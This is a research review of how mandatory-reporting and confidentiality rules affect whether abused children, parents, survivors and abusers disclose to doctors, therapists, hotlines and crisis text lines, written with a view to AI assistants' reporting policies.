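| Had received a warning from someone they asked for help that the person would have to report | 15% | All respondents |
| Changed what they said because of the warning | 61% | The 341 who received a warning |
| Had asked for help from someone who then made a report | 8% | All respondents |
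| Said that the report made things much worse | 51% | The 168 who rated the effect of a report |
| Said that the report made things much better | 2% | The 168 who rated the effect of a report |

The warnings are especially relevant to any service that explains its reporting rules at the start. Of the people who changed what they said after a warning, about a third left things out or misrepresented them, and 23 percent stopped seeking help, either from the person who warned them or from anyone. One respondent left out "any physical parts of abuse towards children", which the reporting laws are meant to uncover. Fewer than 3 percent decided to tell everything so that a report would follow.

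About 29 percent of those who said whom they had been afraid to ask named a relative or friend, slightly more than named a doctor or therapist. Their fear may be justified in states where every adult must report child abuse, but it may be exaggerated elsewhere. Georgia Tech's *Exploring Empathy in Mothers' Decisions to Call Child Protective Services* describes another set of interviews by Fong, in which 74 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, were hesitant to contact child protective services about other people's children even when they suspected abuse or neglect.

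About 140 respondents, roughly 6 percent of the sample, said they had turned to nobody. Yet all of them said this while waiting to chat with the hotline, so they were willing to write to it even after fear had kept them from turning to the people around them.

The 35 percent figure counts anyone who kept quiet even once in a lifetime of asking for help because they feared a report to any authority. When respondents described their fears about public authorities, the most common was that the police would arrest their partner. Losing their children came second, and almost everyone who mentioned it was a woman. The share of parents who kept quiet because they feared a child protection agency must be lower than 35 percent, though the survey doesn't show by how much. The authors also disclosed that they had witnessed and experienced harm from the state's responses to domestic violence.

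Survivors may think a reporting law is right in general and still avoid it when it applies to them. Jordan and Pritchard (2018), in *Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence*, surveyed 388 women who had used Kentucky's regional domestic violence shelters. According to Lippy and colleagues' summary, few opposed mandatory reporting outright, but nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report them. The answers also suggest that some of these women went to a shelter because they did not know the rule, in which case publicizing it better would have kept some of them away.

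### Mothers who are afraid of hurting a baby

The second review by McTavish and colleagues included 33 articles on caregivers. Eighteen concerned drug or alcohol use and ten concerned domestic violence. The other five dealt with recent immigrants, mothers receiving home visits, parents an agency had investigated, and parents of sexually abused children. Dana fits none of these groups well. She does not use drugs or live with a violent partner, and she is afraid of something she might do. None of the articles focused on postnatal depression or on thoughts of harming a baby, although mental health problems were among the things caregivers kept from professionals.

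Dana has some reason to be afraid. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that research links parental depression particularly strongly to neglect, so a professional who hears that a mother is depressed may worry about the baby even if she has done nothing wrong. Professionals also find cases like Dana's hard to judge. Joh-Carnella, Livingston and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the roles of the healthcare and child welfare systems*, interviewed eight doctors and nurse practitioners at a children's hospital in Ontario. The clinicians were confident about reporting an unexplained injury but much less sure about subtler concerns.

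But she has less to hide than a woman who uses heroin. No test will expose her, she has committed no crime, and she may expect sympathy. She could therefore be more willing to speak than the women in the drug studies, so we can't apply their results to her directly.

### Who is most afraid, and are they right?

Some families are much more likely to be investigated than others. Kelley Fong and Nora McCarthy give the American figures in an article in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Three Decades Since Making Ends Meet* (2026). The share of children whose families an agency investigated rose from 3.6 percent in 1996 to 4.8 percent in 2018. About one child in three, and about one Black child in two, goes through an investigation at some point in childhood. Of the parents investigated, 83 percent have household incomes below twice the federal poverty line. Native American children are also overrepresented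 among the more than three million children whose families agencies investigate each year, according to the Council on Contemporary Families' *The Tool We Have*.

Some of the difference may reflect greater need. The Bipartisan Policy Center describes poverty as strongly and consistently correlated with child maltreatment, particularly neglect, and with agency involvement. But Fong and McCarthy point out that professionals can mistake the conditions of poverty for maltreatment, and that most investigations concern neglect. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for judging the agencies, but less to a mother deciding whether to speak, because her chance of an investigation is high either way.

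The hotline survey doesn't show that Black parents hold back the most. About 30 percent of Black respondents had avoided asking someone for help because they feared a report, compared with 36 percent of white respondents, 38 percent of Latino respondents and 40 percent of multiracial respondents. Lippy and colleagues tested these differences and found that they could easily be due to chance. The survey gave no separate figure for Native Americans.

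Black parents may still be more afraid than other parents. The sample included only people who had contacted a hotline, so it left out anyone too frightened to do that, and the question covered the police as well as child protection agencies. Still, the evidence that Black families face more investigations is much stronger than the evidence that Black parents disclose less.

The survey did find racial differences in what happened after a report. Among the few women who described an agency becoming involved, most women of color said the agency had taken their children. Some white women said the same, but more described an agency that achieved nothing, a partner who retaliated, or children who stayed with relatives until the agency finished its report.

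Migrants may also fear deportation. A few respondents, most of them people of color, thought that asking for help could get them or their partner deported. A child protection agency's promise to keep the family together would not reassure them, since the agency doesn't decide who may stay in the country.

Past contact with child protective services also seems to make parents withdraw. *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, which uses data from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, reports that mothers who had recently had such contact were more disengaged from institutions than other mothers. It found no such link when only the father had been in contact. Families in trouble may already have been withdrawing from institutions, so these results do not prove that the contact caused the withdrawal.

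In the interviews on drug use in pregnancy, Ranasingha and colleagues also found that women often feared the child welfare agency because of their own dealings with it or what they had seen happen to others. One woman said she had not been afraid because she had never really known anyone whose family had been involved with it. Few Black parents are likely to be able to say the same, because agencies investigate the families of about half of all Black children.

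These fears are partly justified. Most investigations end within a month or two without a finding of maltreatment, according to Fong and McCarthy, so a mother who thinks a report means losing her child is overestimating the danger. But the investigation is itself an ordeal. An investigator with the power to separate the family visits several times, often unannounced, asks about the family's health and habits, and may question the children's doctors and teachers. Dana has to weigh all of this as well as the small chance of losing her son.

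A mother also can't tell from the national figures how much speaking would add to her risk of being investigated. If her family already sees a caseworker, a school nurse and a clinic every month, she may face an investigation whether she speaks or not, but one frank conversation could account for most of the risk to a mother whom professionals seldom see.

### What happens after a report

The parents in most of these interviews feared a report that had not yet been made. When a professional did make a report, the relationship often survived. Two older American studies of therapy, one by Watson and Levine and one by Steinberg, Levine and Doueck, found that many clients stayed in treatment after their therapist made a report.

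Three of the eight clinicians in Ontario told Joh-Carnella and colleagues that a report had sometimes improved their relationship with a family. One thought a family saw her as having played a key part in getting them support that changed their lives. The clinicians almost always told parents before they made a report, and some said it helped to present the report as support and explain that the law required it. Others had seen trust collapse, especially when parents felt the clinician was accusing them of harming their child. All these accounts come from the clinicians who made the reports, and they might well remember the grateful families more easily than the ones who never came back.

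The wider literature on mandated reporters is less encouraging. In a 2017 review of 44 articles, McTavish and colleagues found that 73 percent described negative experiences with reporting, and 14 percent described positive ones. The negative experiences included damage to relationships with clients. But these percentages are shares of articles, and researchers may be more likely to write about reports that went badly, so the percentages don't show how often reports go badly.

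Even if nearly every client stayed in therapy after a report, the duty to report could still keep many people from confiding, because clients who knew about the duty and kept quiet aren't counted. Staying is also weak evidence of trust, since some of the mothers in the drug studies attended every appointment out of fear.

Some parents do get useful help from an agency. McTavish and colleagues found good experiences in three of the articles in their second review, including referrals to food programs, clothes and toys for the children, less shouting and spanking at home, and a parent who felt more confident. Fong and McCarthy also found that agencies handed out food, clothing, beds and baby supplies. Fong had observed investigations in Connecticut for about six months in 2018, and in the winter of 2023–24 they interviewed 15 officials, service providers, parent advocates and mothers in New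 York City. One New York administrator estimated that more than half of the families received something.

When an investigator asked one mother in Connecticut what was going on, she said at once that she was homeless and had just lost her job. The agency was already investigating her, so she had less to lose by telling the truth and might get help with housing. She had been unable to get that help from any public or nonprofit agency.

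Such help often comes with conditions, however. Both agencies reserved some housing support and childcare priority for families with ongoing cases or families who agreed to accept the agency's services, so a mother might have to accept more monitoring to get more help. Connecticut and New York also have relatively generous services, and reformers cite their agencies as models, so parents elsewhere may get less. Even in Connecticut, Fong had earlier found that investigations left families apprehensive and less willing to engage with other institutions, including when the agency closed the case.

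### How common is it?

These studies can't show what proportion of parents hold back. Most of the interviewers found their subjects through clinics, treatment programs or community services, and the big survey used a hotline. These methods miss parents who avoided every kind of help, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. They also overrepresent families with drug problems or violent partners, where the fear is probably strongest, which makes the effect look larger than it is among parents in general. Nobody knows which error is bigger, so the hotline survey's 35 percent can't be used as an estimate for parents in general or for mothers like Dana.

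The interviews are also poor at separating fear of a report from shame. A pregnant woman who hides her drinking may fear the agency, her doctor's disapproval and what the alcohol has done to the baby, all at once. She may not know what she would have told a doctor who had no duty to report her. The surveys have the same weakness, because none of them compared parents who faced a reporting rule with similar parents who did not. Changes in the law can make that comparison possible, such as new state rules on drug use in pregnancy or Maryland's change to what therapists had to report about abusers in treatment.

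## Do abused children and teenagers hold back when adults must report?

Some do. Many teenagers say they would tell a doctor less, or avoid one, if their parents might find out. In one small American study, most people who had been sexually assaulted as teenagers had avoided official help at least partly because they expected others to find out. But more than 200 abused children have given a crisis text line the details it needed to report their families, often after a counselor explained what that would mean. The listeners in all these studies were people, not AI assistants, and most of the studies did not focus on abuse at home.

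### A doctor's promise, with and without exceptions

The best experiment on this question, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997), is almost thirty years old. Researchers randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban high schools in California to hear one of three versions of a taped doctor's appointment. The doctor promised to keep everything secret in one version, promised confidentiality with stated exceptions in another, and didn't mention confidentiality in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

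Promises of confidentiality, whether full or conditional, made students more willing to talk. Of those who heard no promise, 39 percent were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 46.5 percent of those who heard one. The share who would see the doctor again rose from 53 to 67 percent. But the exceptions in the conditional promise made students less willing to return, with 62 percent willing to do so compared with 72 percent after the full promise.

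The ten-point gap between the two promises is this trial's closest evidence on how people might respond to an assistant that states its exceptions. Both taped doctors discussed confidentiality and promised some of it, so the exceptions are the most likely reason for the gap. Comparing the conditional promise with no mention of confidentiality is less informative about the exceptions, because the conditional promise reassures students while also telling them that some things won't be kept secret.

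OpenAI could not honestly promise full confidentiality, because its reviewers can alert parents and the police. It can only state the exceptions or keep quiet about them. In the trial, 62 percent of students were willing to return to the doctor who stated the exceptions, compared with 53 percent for the doctor who said nothing about confidentiality. Each group had fewer than 200 students, so some of that gap could be due to chance, but the trial gives no reason to think that hiding the exceptions would make teenagers more willing to come back.

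This is weak evidence about abused children. The students were imagining a doctor's visit, so their answers had no consequences for them, and most presumably had no abuse to hide. A student who worries about drinking can assume that a rule about reporting abuse doesn't apply to him, but Marcus would know that it applied to him. The exceptions to confidentiality might therefore put off far more than ten in a hundred abused children, or fewer if many of them want an adult to step in. The ten-point gap was also about return visits, and a teenager who comes back may still not mention the abuse.

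Some evidence about what teenagers actually disclosed, rather than what they expected to disclose, comes from prevention research in *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003). Teenagers were 7 percent less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts if the consent form warned that staff might have to tell parents or other professionals, according to a summary in *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021). The summary doesn't make clear whether this means 7 percentage points. If it does, the effect could be very large, because only a minority of teenagers have such thoughts to disclose.

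### Fear that parents will find out

Teenagers may be more afraid of a parent than of an agency. In *Confidentiality in health care*, Cheng and colleagues (1993) surveyed 1,295 students at three high schools in central Massachusetts. A quarter said they would go without health care in some situations if their parents might find out, and 58 percent had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. Of the students with a regular doctor, 86 percent would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57 percent would do so about a question on pregnancy, AIDS or drugs that they wanted to keep private. Only about a third of the students knew they had a right to confidentiality on some health matters.

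Teenagers who avoid care because of worries about confidentiality may be the ones who most need it. NEJM Clinician summarized an analysis of interviews with 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls from a large national study of American adolescents. Boys who had gone without care for this reason were more likely than other boys to have serious symptoms of depression, to have thought about suicide and to have attempted it. The worry did not necessarily cause the depression, since being depressed may make a boy more worried about privacy.

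Fox and colleagues carried out the closest recent equivalent of the 1993 survey. Through Instagram advertisements, they recruited more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had harmed themselves or thought about suicide and had received mental health treatment. The teenagers most often said they hid this from a doctor or therapist because they feared a parent would find out. They were most likely to tell a health professional when asked directly, though many still concealed the truth. They told friends more often than anyone else.

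How a therapist told parents also seemed to matter. Teenagers whose therapist had told a parent without involving the teenager in the decision thought they were less likely to disclose again, and got on worse with their parents. This may partly reflect how serious the cases were, since a therapist is more likely to act alone in an emergency. Of the participants who gave their details, 95 percent were female at birth and only 13 percent were heterosexual, so the findings are weak evidence about a boy like Marcus.

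Researchers have paid much less attention to younger children. For *A Matter of Trust* (2024), Kafka, Kothgassner and Felnhofer interviewed 11 patients aged 7 to 15 at a day clinic in Vienna. They gave each child 37 cards naming things a child might want to keep secret, from smoking to suicidal thoughts, and asked which ones a therapist would tell the parents. Almost all the children accepted that a therapist should pass on something really dangerous. Several had found out that a therapist had told their parents something else, usually because a parent brought it up at home. One of them didn't mind very much, but had started telling therapists less.

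Another patient had two therapists, one at the clinic who passed things on to the parents and one outside who never did. The patient told the first therapist anything that was too hard to say to the parents directly, and told the second everything else. This worked only because the patient knew which therapist would tell the parents. A teenager who is unsure whether an assistant will alert a parent can't rely on it to pass on a message or to keep a secret.

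Some young people don't believe a promise of secrecy even when they understand it. *Seen but not heard* reports interviews with young people in the United Kingdom who had been referred to mental health services because they were suicidal. Most had hoped to get help. One had been afraid of being taken to hospital or having staff tell a parent, and said, "I understood it's confidential but… don't know, I can't trust anyone."

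### Survivors of sexual assault

Ford's students were not thinking about abuse in particular, but for *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 survivors of a sexual assault between the ages of 12 and 17. They analyzed 21 of the interviews. They say nobody had previously studied how reporting laws affect what teenagers do after an assault.

In one northeastern state, specialist nurses who treated anyone under 18 after a sexual assault had to tell the child protection agency. To decide whether to take the case, the agency contacted the teenager's parents and often the alleged attacker. It then had to send the case to the police and the prosecutor, even if it took no action itself. So teenagers in that state were largely right if they thought their parents and the police would find out if they went to hospital.

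Nine of the 21 survivors considered getting help from a hospital or another official service but decided against it mainly because others would find out. Seven more stayed away partly for this reason, but mainly because they thought the assault wasn't serious enough, doubted that anyone could help, or did not yet see it as an assault. Two received medical care without knowing about the rule and would have acted differently if they had known. The rule made no difference to the other three.

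The survivors talked most about the police and their parents. One had been assaulted by a partner at 13 or 14 and had friends who had gone to the police without result. He expected a report to achieve nothing except to let his attacker know he had told someone. He had also been doing "some illegal things". A woman who was 14 or 15 at the time said that if a hospital had told her it was calling her mother, she would have asked to use the bathroom and left. Another was terrified that her parents would learn she had been drinking. Most never mentioned the child protection agency, though one girl's main worry once the process began was "being taken away from my house".

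They were also afraid of losing control over what happened next. When a family friend who lived with her was repeatedly assaulting her, one woman nearly told her school social worker, whom she liked very much. She held back because she thought the social worker might tell her mother or call the police. She said she would probably have gone to the police if she had been allowed to choose, but at that age she would have resisted anyone who made her go. She still thinks she was right not to tell. Others waited until they turned 18 so that the person they told could no longer do anything about it.

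The way this study recruited participants makes its three-quarters figure an unreliable estimate of how many teenage survivors are deterred by reporting rules. Shaw and colleagues had hoped to find many of their participants at a hospital, but only nine eligible patients came in between July 2018 and November 2019, and two of them took part. The other 20 participants answered flyers and posts from rape crisis centers and similar organizations. As a result, most of the sample had not sought medical care as teenagers. A study that recruited mainly through hospitals would have included more people whom the rule had not deterred. But this study probably also missed survivors who had still told nobody, since they are unlikely to answer a flyer from a rape crisis center.

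The participants were between 15 and 55 years old, and one was describing an assault from 41 years earlier. Memories that old may include things the person learned later. The study also counted a broad range of fears as fear of reporting. The woman who would have slipped out of the hospital was thinking about parental consent, and some of the others did not know that reporting laws existed. A hospital might well call a 14-year-old's mother even in a state without a reporting law, so repealing the law would not necessarily have led these teenagers to go to the hospital.

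Shaw and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting helped none of the 21, but one case is harder to classify. A relative's live-in boyfriend abused a girl from the age of nine until she was 13. She told a friend at school, the friend told a teacher, and by the end of the day she had spoken to a counselor, her family, a hospital and the police. She said she would have stopped it if she could, but much of what she hated was the speed. She had asked for the rest of the school day "to breathe" and for her mother to come in afterwards. When she spoke to the researchers at 16, she was satisfied with how the criminal case against the man was going. Reporting went against her wishes but may still have protected her, and perhaps other children.

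### Why children wait to tell

Reporting laws can explain only some of children's silence about abuse, because children have many other reasons for keeping quiet. *What Do Survivors of Child Sexual Abuse Believe Will Facilitate Early Disclosure* cites research suggesting that victims of child sexual abuse can take up to 18 years on average to tell anyone, and that about 28 percent never do.

Shame is one of the most common reasons abused children hold back. *Disclosing Child Sexual Abuse to a Health Professional*, which pools interview studies, found that children and adults described guilt and self-blame, which could grow over the years. Some also expected that nobody would believe them, and some were too confused by what had happened to describe it. A listener's promise to tell nobody does not remove any of these obstacles. A girl who blames herself for the abuse, for example, may not want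 even that listener to know.

Loyalty is harder to separate from fear of a report. *Youth Perspectives of Neglect Signs and Help-Seeking* (Cohen, Marey-Sarwan and Gross Manos, 2024) describes a study by Lavi and Katz of investigators' interviews with young children in Israel who had very probably suffered neglect. Many of the children tried to explain their parents' behavior, and fear and sadness about what outsiders might do often made it hard for them to talk about the neglect at all. They were already talking to an investigator, so it was too late to prevent a report. They seem to have been protecting their parents from what would come after it.

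Threats can silence a child whether or not the law requires adults to report. In *They Aren't Going to Do Jack Shit* (Schwab-Reese, Cash and colleagues, 2022), a study of messages to a crisis text line, some young people said their parents had forced them to lie to child protection investigators. One wrote that a brother had threatened to kill them unless they took back what they had said. Such a threat depends on the abuser finding out, so it would lose much of its force if the child could be certain that the listener would tell nobody. A report usually brings an investigator to the house, so for a child in this position, fear of a report is much the same as fear of the abuser.

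Other young people feared the intervention itself. *What I couldn’t do before, I can do now* is based on interviews with young adults who had stopped injuring themselves. As teenagers, some had thought that outside help would worsen the conflict between their parents, or that a social worker would take them away from their family, so they kept up a façade for adults. One went to a psychologist because their parents insisted, but never told the psychologist anything. Similarly, some mothers kept every appointment but hid their drug use.

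It is difficult to say how much each reason contributes. *Possible paths to increase detection of child sexual abuse* points out that earlier reviews have often mixed children's accounts with those of adults looking back. A man of 40 may remember shame most clearly because he has felt it ever since, and may have forgotten that at nine he mainly feared the police would take his father away. Most of this research is also about sexual abuse, and children may feel more shame about that than Marcus does about a beating.

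Disclosing abuse is also rarely a single event. Alaggia and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and found that disclosure develops through repeated exchanges with other people, according to a summary in *Approaches to Assessment and Intervention with Children and Young People*. A child may say a little, see how the listener reacts, and then decide whether to say more. If the listener has to report after the first hint, the child may deny everything before anyone has learned how bad the abuse is.

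Few teenagers tell a mandated reporter about abuse. Shaw and colleagues cite a 1995 national survey in which adolescents had told a mandated reporter, such as a police officer, doctor or teacher, about only 7 percent of the sexual assaults they had disclosed to anyone. Fear of a report may be one reason the figure is so low, but teenagers also tell their friends about most other things before they tell a teacher.

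### Abuse disclosed by text message

Some survivors of child sexual abuse first disclose the abuse to strangers online. *Unveiling Child Sexual Abuse Disclosure in China* examined 353 cases that survivors had described on an internet forum. In 294 of them (83 percent), the survivor was telling someone for the first time. Another 52 had come to light earlier, and four of those had reached the police. The forum offered company and anonymity but could not send anyone to help.

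Crisis Text Line, an American service whose trained volunteers answer text messages, lets people write anonymously but can also report abuse. It is the closest parallel to an AI assistant in this research, because a child types about trouble at home to a stranger at any hour. Schwab-Reese, Kanuri and Cash (2019), in *Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service*, read all 244 conversations between October 2015 and July 2017 that led to a mandatory report. They came from 236 young people, who were 14 on average and as young as seven.

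These young people were direct. When an automatic message asked what was wrong, 44 percent mentioned abuse in their first reply. One wrote, "My dads abusing me and I have no escape." Half named their mother as an abuser, 46 percent named their father, and some named both. Physical abuse was the most common kind. The abuse had happened before in 93 percent of the conversations that made clear whether it was the first time. Nearly a quarter of the young people also said they wanted to die.

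The service does not automatically know who is writing. After a child disclosed abuse, the counselor was supposed to explain that counselors are mandated reporters and would have to make a report if they learned enough to identify the child, such as a name and address. *I'm here to listen* (Cash, Murfree and Schwab-Reese, 2020) examines how counselors handled this in the same 244 conversations. They most often responded to the disclosure with sympathy. When they explained the reporting rule, many checked that the child understood it and encouraged the child to think about what could happen after giving a name. The law still required a report if the counselor had enough information, but in practice the child could decide whether to provide it.

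So a good number of abused children will accept a report if they have some say in it. The number who refused is unknown, because all 244 conversations ended in a report. The 2019 study also looked at 50 other conversations, chosen at random from those that contained words such as "abused" or "molested". More than half of the people who described child abuse in these conversations were writing about the past. But some children were in danger at the time and would not give their name or location because they feared the consequences of a report. One said that a stepfather finding out "would be worse". These children held back because of the reporting rule, but they had already told the counselor about the abuse and could still get advice and sympathy.

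A child on the text line could describe everything before deciding whether to give his name. An abused child who writes to ChatGPT may not have this choice. If he has an account, the company may already have his email address or phone number, and the account may be linked to a parent's. Marcus would have to decide whether to confide before he typed anything, without knowing what the company could work out about him.

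A reputation for calling the police can hurt even an anonymous service. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026) reports interviews with 39 people in Oregon, aged 18 to 25, who had ever thought about suicide. Many valued the anonymity of texting. One, whom the study calls Oliver, remembered friends saying that 988, the national crisis line, would call the police straight away. He looked into it and decided that this was untrue, but some of the fear remained. The study cites Crisis Text Line's figure that fewer than 1 percent of its conversations lead to a visit from an ambulance or the police. Oliver's experience suggests that publishing a low rate may reassure people less than a company would hope.

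Many of the young people on the text line doubted that a report would help. In 168 of the 244 conversations, counselors asked whether the young person had looked for help before, and 140 said yes. Most had turned to friends, parents or other relatives, and smaller numbers to therapists, schools, the police or the child protection agency. In the 2022 study by Schwab-Reese and colleagues, none of those who discussed their experience with the agency described it as positive. Some said that nobody had followed up on a report. One said that caseworkers had explained that things had to get worse before they could step in, and then left. This group was bound to have a more negative view, because children whom an agency had already helped would have had less reason to text a crisis line.

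Still, they had some grounds for pessimism. The same article cites a survey by Bottoms and colleagues. When victims in that survey told someone, the abuse stopped in only a third of sexual abuse cases, a quarter of physical abuse cases and an eighth of emotional abuse cases. They had mostly told friends or relatives, who may have had little power to stop it. But a child who has told someone and seen nothing change has less reason to try again, whether or not the next person has to report.

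### Children who want someone to act

Some children disclose abuse because they want it reported. Several of the young people who contacted Crisis Text Line wanted help reporting the abuse, some after relatives or other adults had done nothing. Others wrote because a custody arrangement was about to send them to stay with the parent who abused them, and they needed someone to stop the visit.

A few children go to the authorities themselves. *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People* (Tarpey-Brown, Kirwan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 Australian studies of migrant families. In one study, 22 South Sudanese parents described conflicts with their children over discipline. The parents regarded physical punishment as a normal part of raising a child, but their children saw it as violence, and some had reported them to child protection services for abuse. This account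 comes from the parents, so we don't know what the children hoped would happen or whether they were glad afterwards.

Two of the survivors Shaw and colleagues interviewed had wanted adults to do more. One was 17 when a student in her college dormitory assaulted her several times. She told everyone who would listen, including a dean and the police, because she wanted him out of the building. Nobody moved him, and she eventually changed colleges. The other was also 17 when a group of schoolmates assaulted her at a party. Teachers, coaches and a guidance counselor found out, but none reported it. She believes she would have coped better, and been better able to get justice later, "had mandated reporters done their job". The study counts both women among those for whom reporting rules made no difference, although the second woman's complaint is that nobody followed them.

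A listener who could only keep a secret would not have helped either of them much. Some of the young adults who had stopped injuring themselves said that as teenagers they had trusted a friend, but the friend could not change anything their parents did. An assistant that never reports is in a similar position. Marcus might find it easy to talk to and still be living with his stepfather a year later.

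A child may change their mind about wanting a report. A boy who would avoid one on Sunday night may ask for one a month later, after a worse beating or after someone has explained what a social worker would do. The woman who never told her school social worker thought she would probably have agreed to involve the police if the decision had been hers. One recommendation from a study of 17 young people in Victoria, Australia, was that services explain their reporting duties to young people more consistently. Tarpey-Brown and colleagues include the study in their review.

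## What happened when laws on confidentiality and reporting changed?

When a law made it riskier to ask for help, the people it affected usually asked less often. Family planning clinics in England lost a third of their under-16 patients in a year when doctors needed a parent's consent. A Maryland clinic almost entirely stopped hearing from men who had abused children once its psychiatrists had to report them. But child protection agencies have also found more abused children after governments required professionals to report abuse. None of these laws concerned AI.

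Changes in the law can provide the comparison that the interviews and surveys lacked. If a new rule affects one group but not a similar group, the second group gives some idea of what would have happened to the first without the rule. Economists call this a natural experiment. A natural experiment is only as reliable as its comparison, and some of the best-known studies have no comparison group.

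### Men who had abused children

From 1964, psychiatrists in Maryland had to report abuse they suspected after examining or interviewing a child, but not abuse that an adult patient admitted. The state extended the duty in 1988 to admissions patients made during therapy, and in 1989 to what they said at their first assessment, so psychiatrists also had to report abuse that happened before treatment.

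In 1991, the psychiatrist Fred Berlin and his colleagues Malin and Dean published the Johns Hopkins Sexual Disorders Clinic's counts of disclosures during treatment and of men who sought help on their own. Patients disclosed about 21 possible acts of abuse a year before the 1988 amendment and none afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*. Over the ten years before the 1989 amendment, 73 men unknown to the police came to the clinic of their own accord because of possible child sexual abuse. That number also fell to zero. In Psychiatric Times' *Mandatory Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse* (2014), Berlin wrote that both figures had stayed close to zero since.

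The fall is too large to be luck. If an average of seven men a year had still been coming forward, the probability of a year with none would be less than one in a thousand. The timing also suggests that the law caused the fall, because each kind of admission stopped after the amendment that covered it.

Still, these counts come from one clinic, with no comparison clinic in a state where the law stayed the same. The men may have gone to a lawyer, or to a therapist in another state. Some may have come to the same clinic and kept quiet, since the staff could recognize an abuser only by what he admitted. The clinicians may also have acted differently. After the amendments they had to tell patients about the reporting rule as part of obtaining consent, and Berlin notes that some psychiatrists advise patients not to reveal anything reportable. Because the law and the explicit warning arrived together,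 the figures don't isolate the effect of either.

The effect on children is less clear. One of the 73 men had touched a child's upper thigh and felt privately excited, and Berlin says that admissions like this let the clinic step in early, but the counts don't show how much abuse the treatment prevented. They do suggest that the amendments failed to get more abuse reported, because a duty to report admissions produces no reports if nobody admits anything.

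Fear of being reported was probably not the only thing keeping such men away. Berlin also describes an anonymous online survey of 193 people attracted to children, run by the organization B4U-ACT. When asked why they had not sought treatment, 57 percent said they feared that a professional would not keep their feelings confidential, but 85 percent said they expected to be misunderstood. Many were afraid of being reported even though they had never touched a child and there might have been nothing to report.

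### Therapists who must warn a potential victim

After the *Tarasoff* case, most American states adopted some version of the duty to warn, but at different times and in different forms. Some required therapists to act on a serious threat, while others only allowed them to break confidentiality if they thought it necessary. The economist Griffin Edwards used these differences to estimate the laws' effect on the murder rate. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Edwards concluded that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5 percent, or about 0.4 for every 100,000 people. If that is right, the mandatory laws led to more homicides than they prevented.

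His method, called fixed effects, compares each state with its own past. Suppose homicides in a state that adopts the duty fall from 8.0 to 7.9 per 100,000, while in states that make no change they fall from 6.0 to 5.5 over the same years. The method ignores the fact that the first state was always more violent. It also allows for the national decline. The first state's rate fell by 0.1 when it might have been expected to fall by 0.5, and the method attributes the difference of 0.4 to the law. In simplified form, Edwards estimated

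log(homicide rate) = a × mandatory duty + b × optional duty + state effect + year effect + other factors

where the number of interest is a. The other factors included unemployment, police spending, beer taxes and rough measures of cocaine use. He also let each state follow its own trend over time.

*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), a doctoral thesis, contains an earlier version of the study and describes its checks in detail. The data covered 1981 to 2003, when about 80 percent of states changed their law. When Edwards left out killings by strangers, whom a therapist could seldom have warned anyone about, the estimated effect on homicide grew by about seven percentage points. Duties created by judges had much the same effect as those created by legislators, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply reacting to rising crime. The laws seemed to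 have almost no effect on manslaughter, robbery or car theft. Laws that made warning optional had no clear effect on homicide, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. AI companies' referrals to police are closer to these optional warnings.

These are good checks, but the full size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that about 10 percent of killers in the United Kingdom had recently been in contact with mental health services. If the American share was similar, killings by patients would have to rise by about half to raise total homicides by 5 percent. Edwards replies, in effect, that the relevant group is larger because it includes people the laws deterred from becoming patients. That makes the result more plausible, but therapy would still have to prevent a great many murders.

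Many of the laws also date from the 1980s, when crack cocaine was changing the murder rate much more in some cities than in others. Edwards measured cocaine use by arrests in some years and drug deaths in others, and he acknowledges that good data are scarce. His classification of states is also debatable. He counted 33 with a mandatory duty, while other scholars have counted 27, partly because he included states whose courts had said only that they would impose one in a suitable case.

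The figures also don't show who changed their behavior. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided therapy, or therapists may have turned away risky patients. Edwards does not try to separate these explanations. In surveys he cites, a quarter of therapists in the 1970s and 60 percent in a later study thought patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. He warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

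A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), estimated that the laws raised teenage suicides by about 9 percent and had no such effect on adults. A duty to warn concerns threats to other people, so suicidal teenagers would have to be reacting to a more general loss of trust. That is possible, given how much teenagers worry about what a therapist will tell their parents. But the lack of a similar effect on adults is hard to reconcile with the estimated rise in homicides. Adults commit most murders, and if the laws had damaged their therapy enough to cause hundreds of killings a year, we would expect some rise in adult suicide too.

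### Contraception for under-16s in England

The English case is closest to a parental alert because it concerned whether a parent would find out. In the early 1980s, a doctor in England could prescribe contraceptives to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, a mother with several daughters, went to court to stop this, and the Court of Appeal ruled in her favor on December 20, 1984. Doctors then needed a parent's consent except in an emergency or with a court's permission, as a minister explained in Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. In October 1985, the House of Lords reversed the decision by three votes to two, and the health department reinstated its old guidance (Hansard, 1985).

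The restriction began and ended on known dates and did not apply to girls aged 16 and 17. Hansard (1987) gives the number of girls who attended family planning clinics in England.

| Age | 1984 | 1985 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 17,400 | 11,600 | −33% |
| 16 and 17 | 93,100 | 88,900 | −5% |

If attendance had fallen only as much among the younger girls as among the older ones, about 5,000 more of the younger girls would have come to a clinic in 1985. The ruling's effect may have been a little larger, since the 1985 figure includes more than two months after the House of Lords lifted the restriction.

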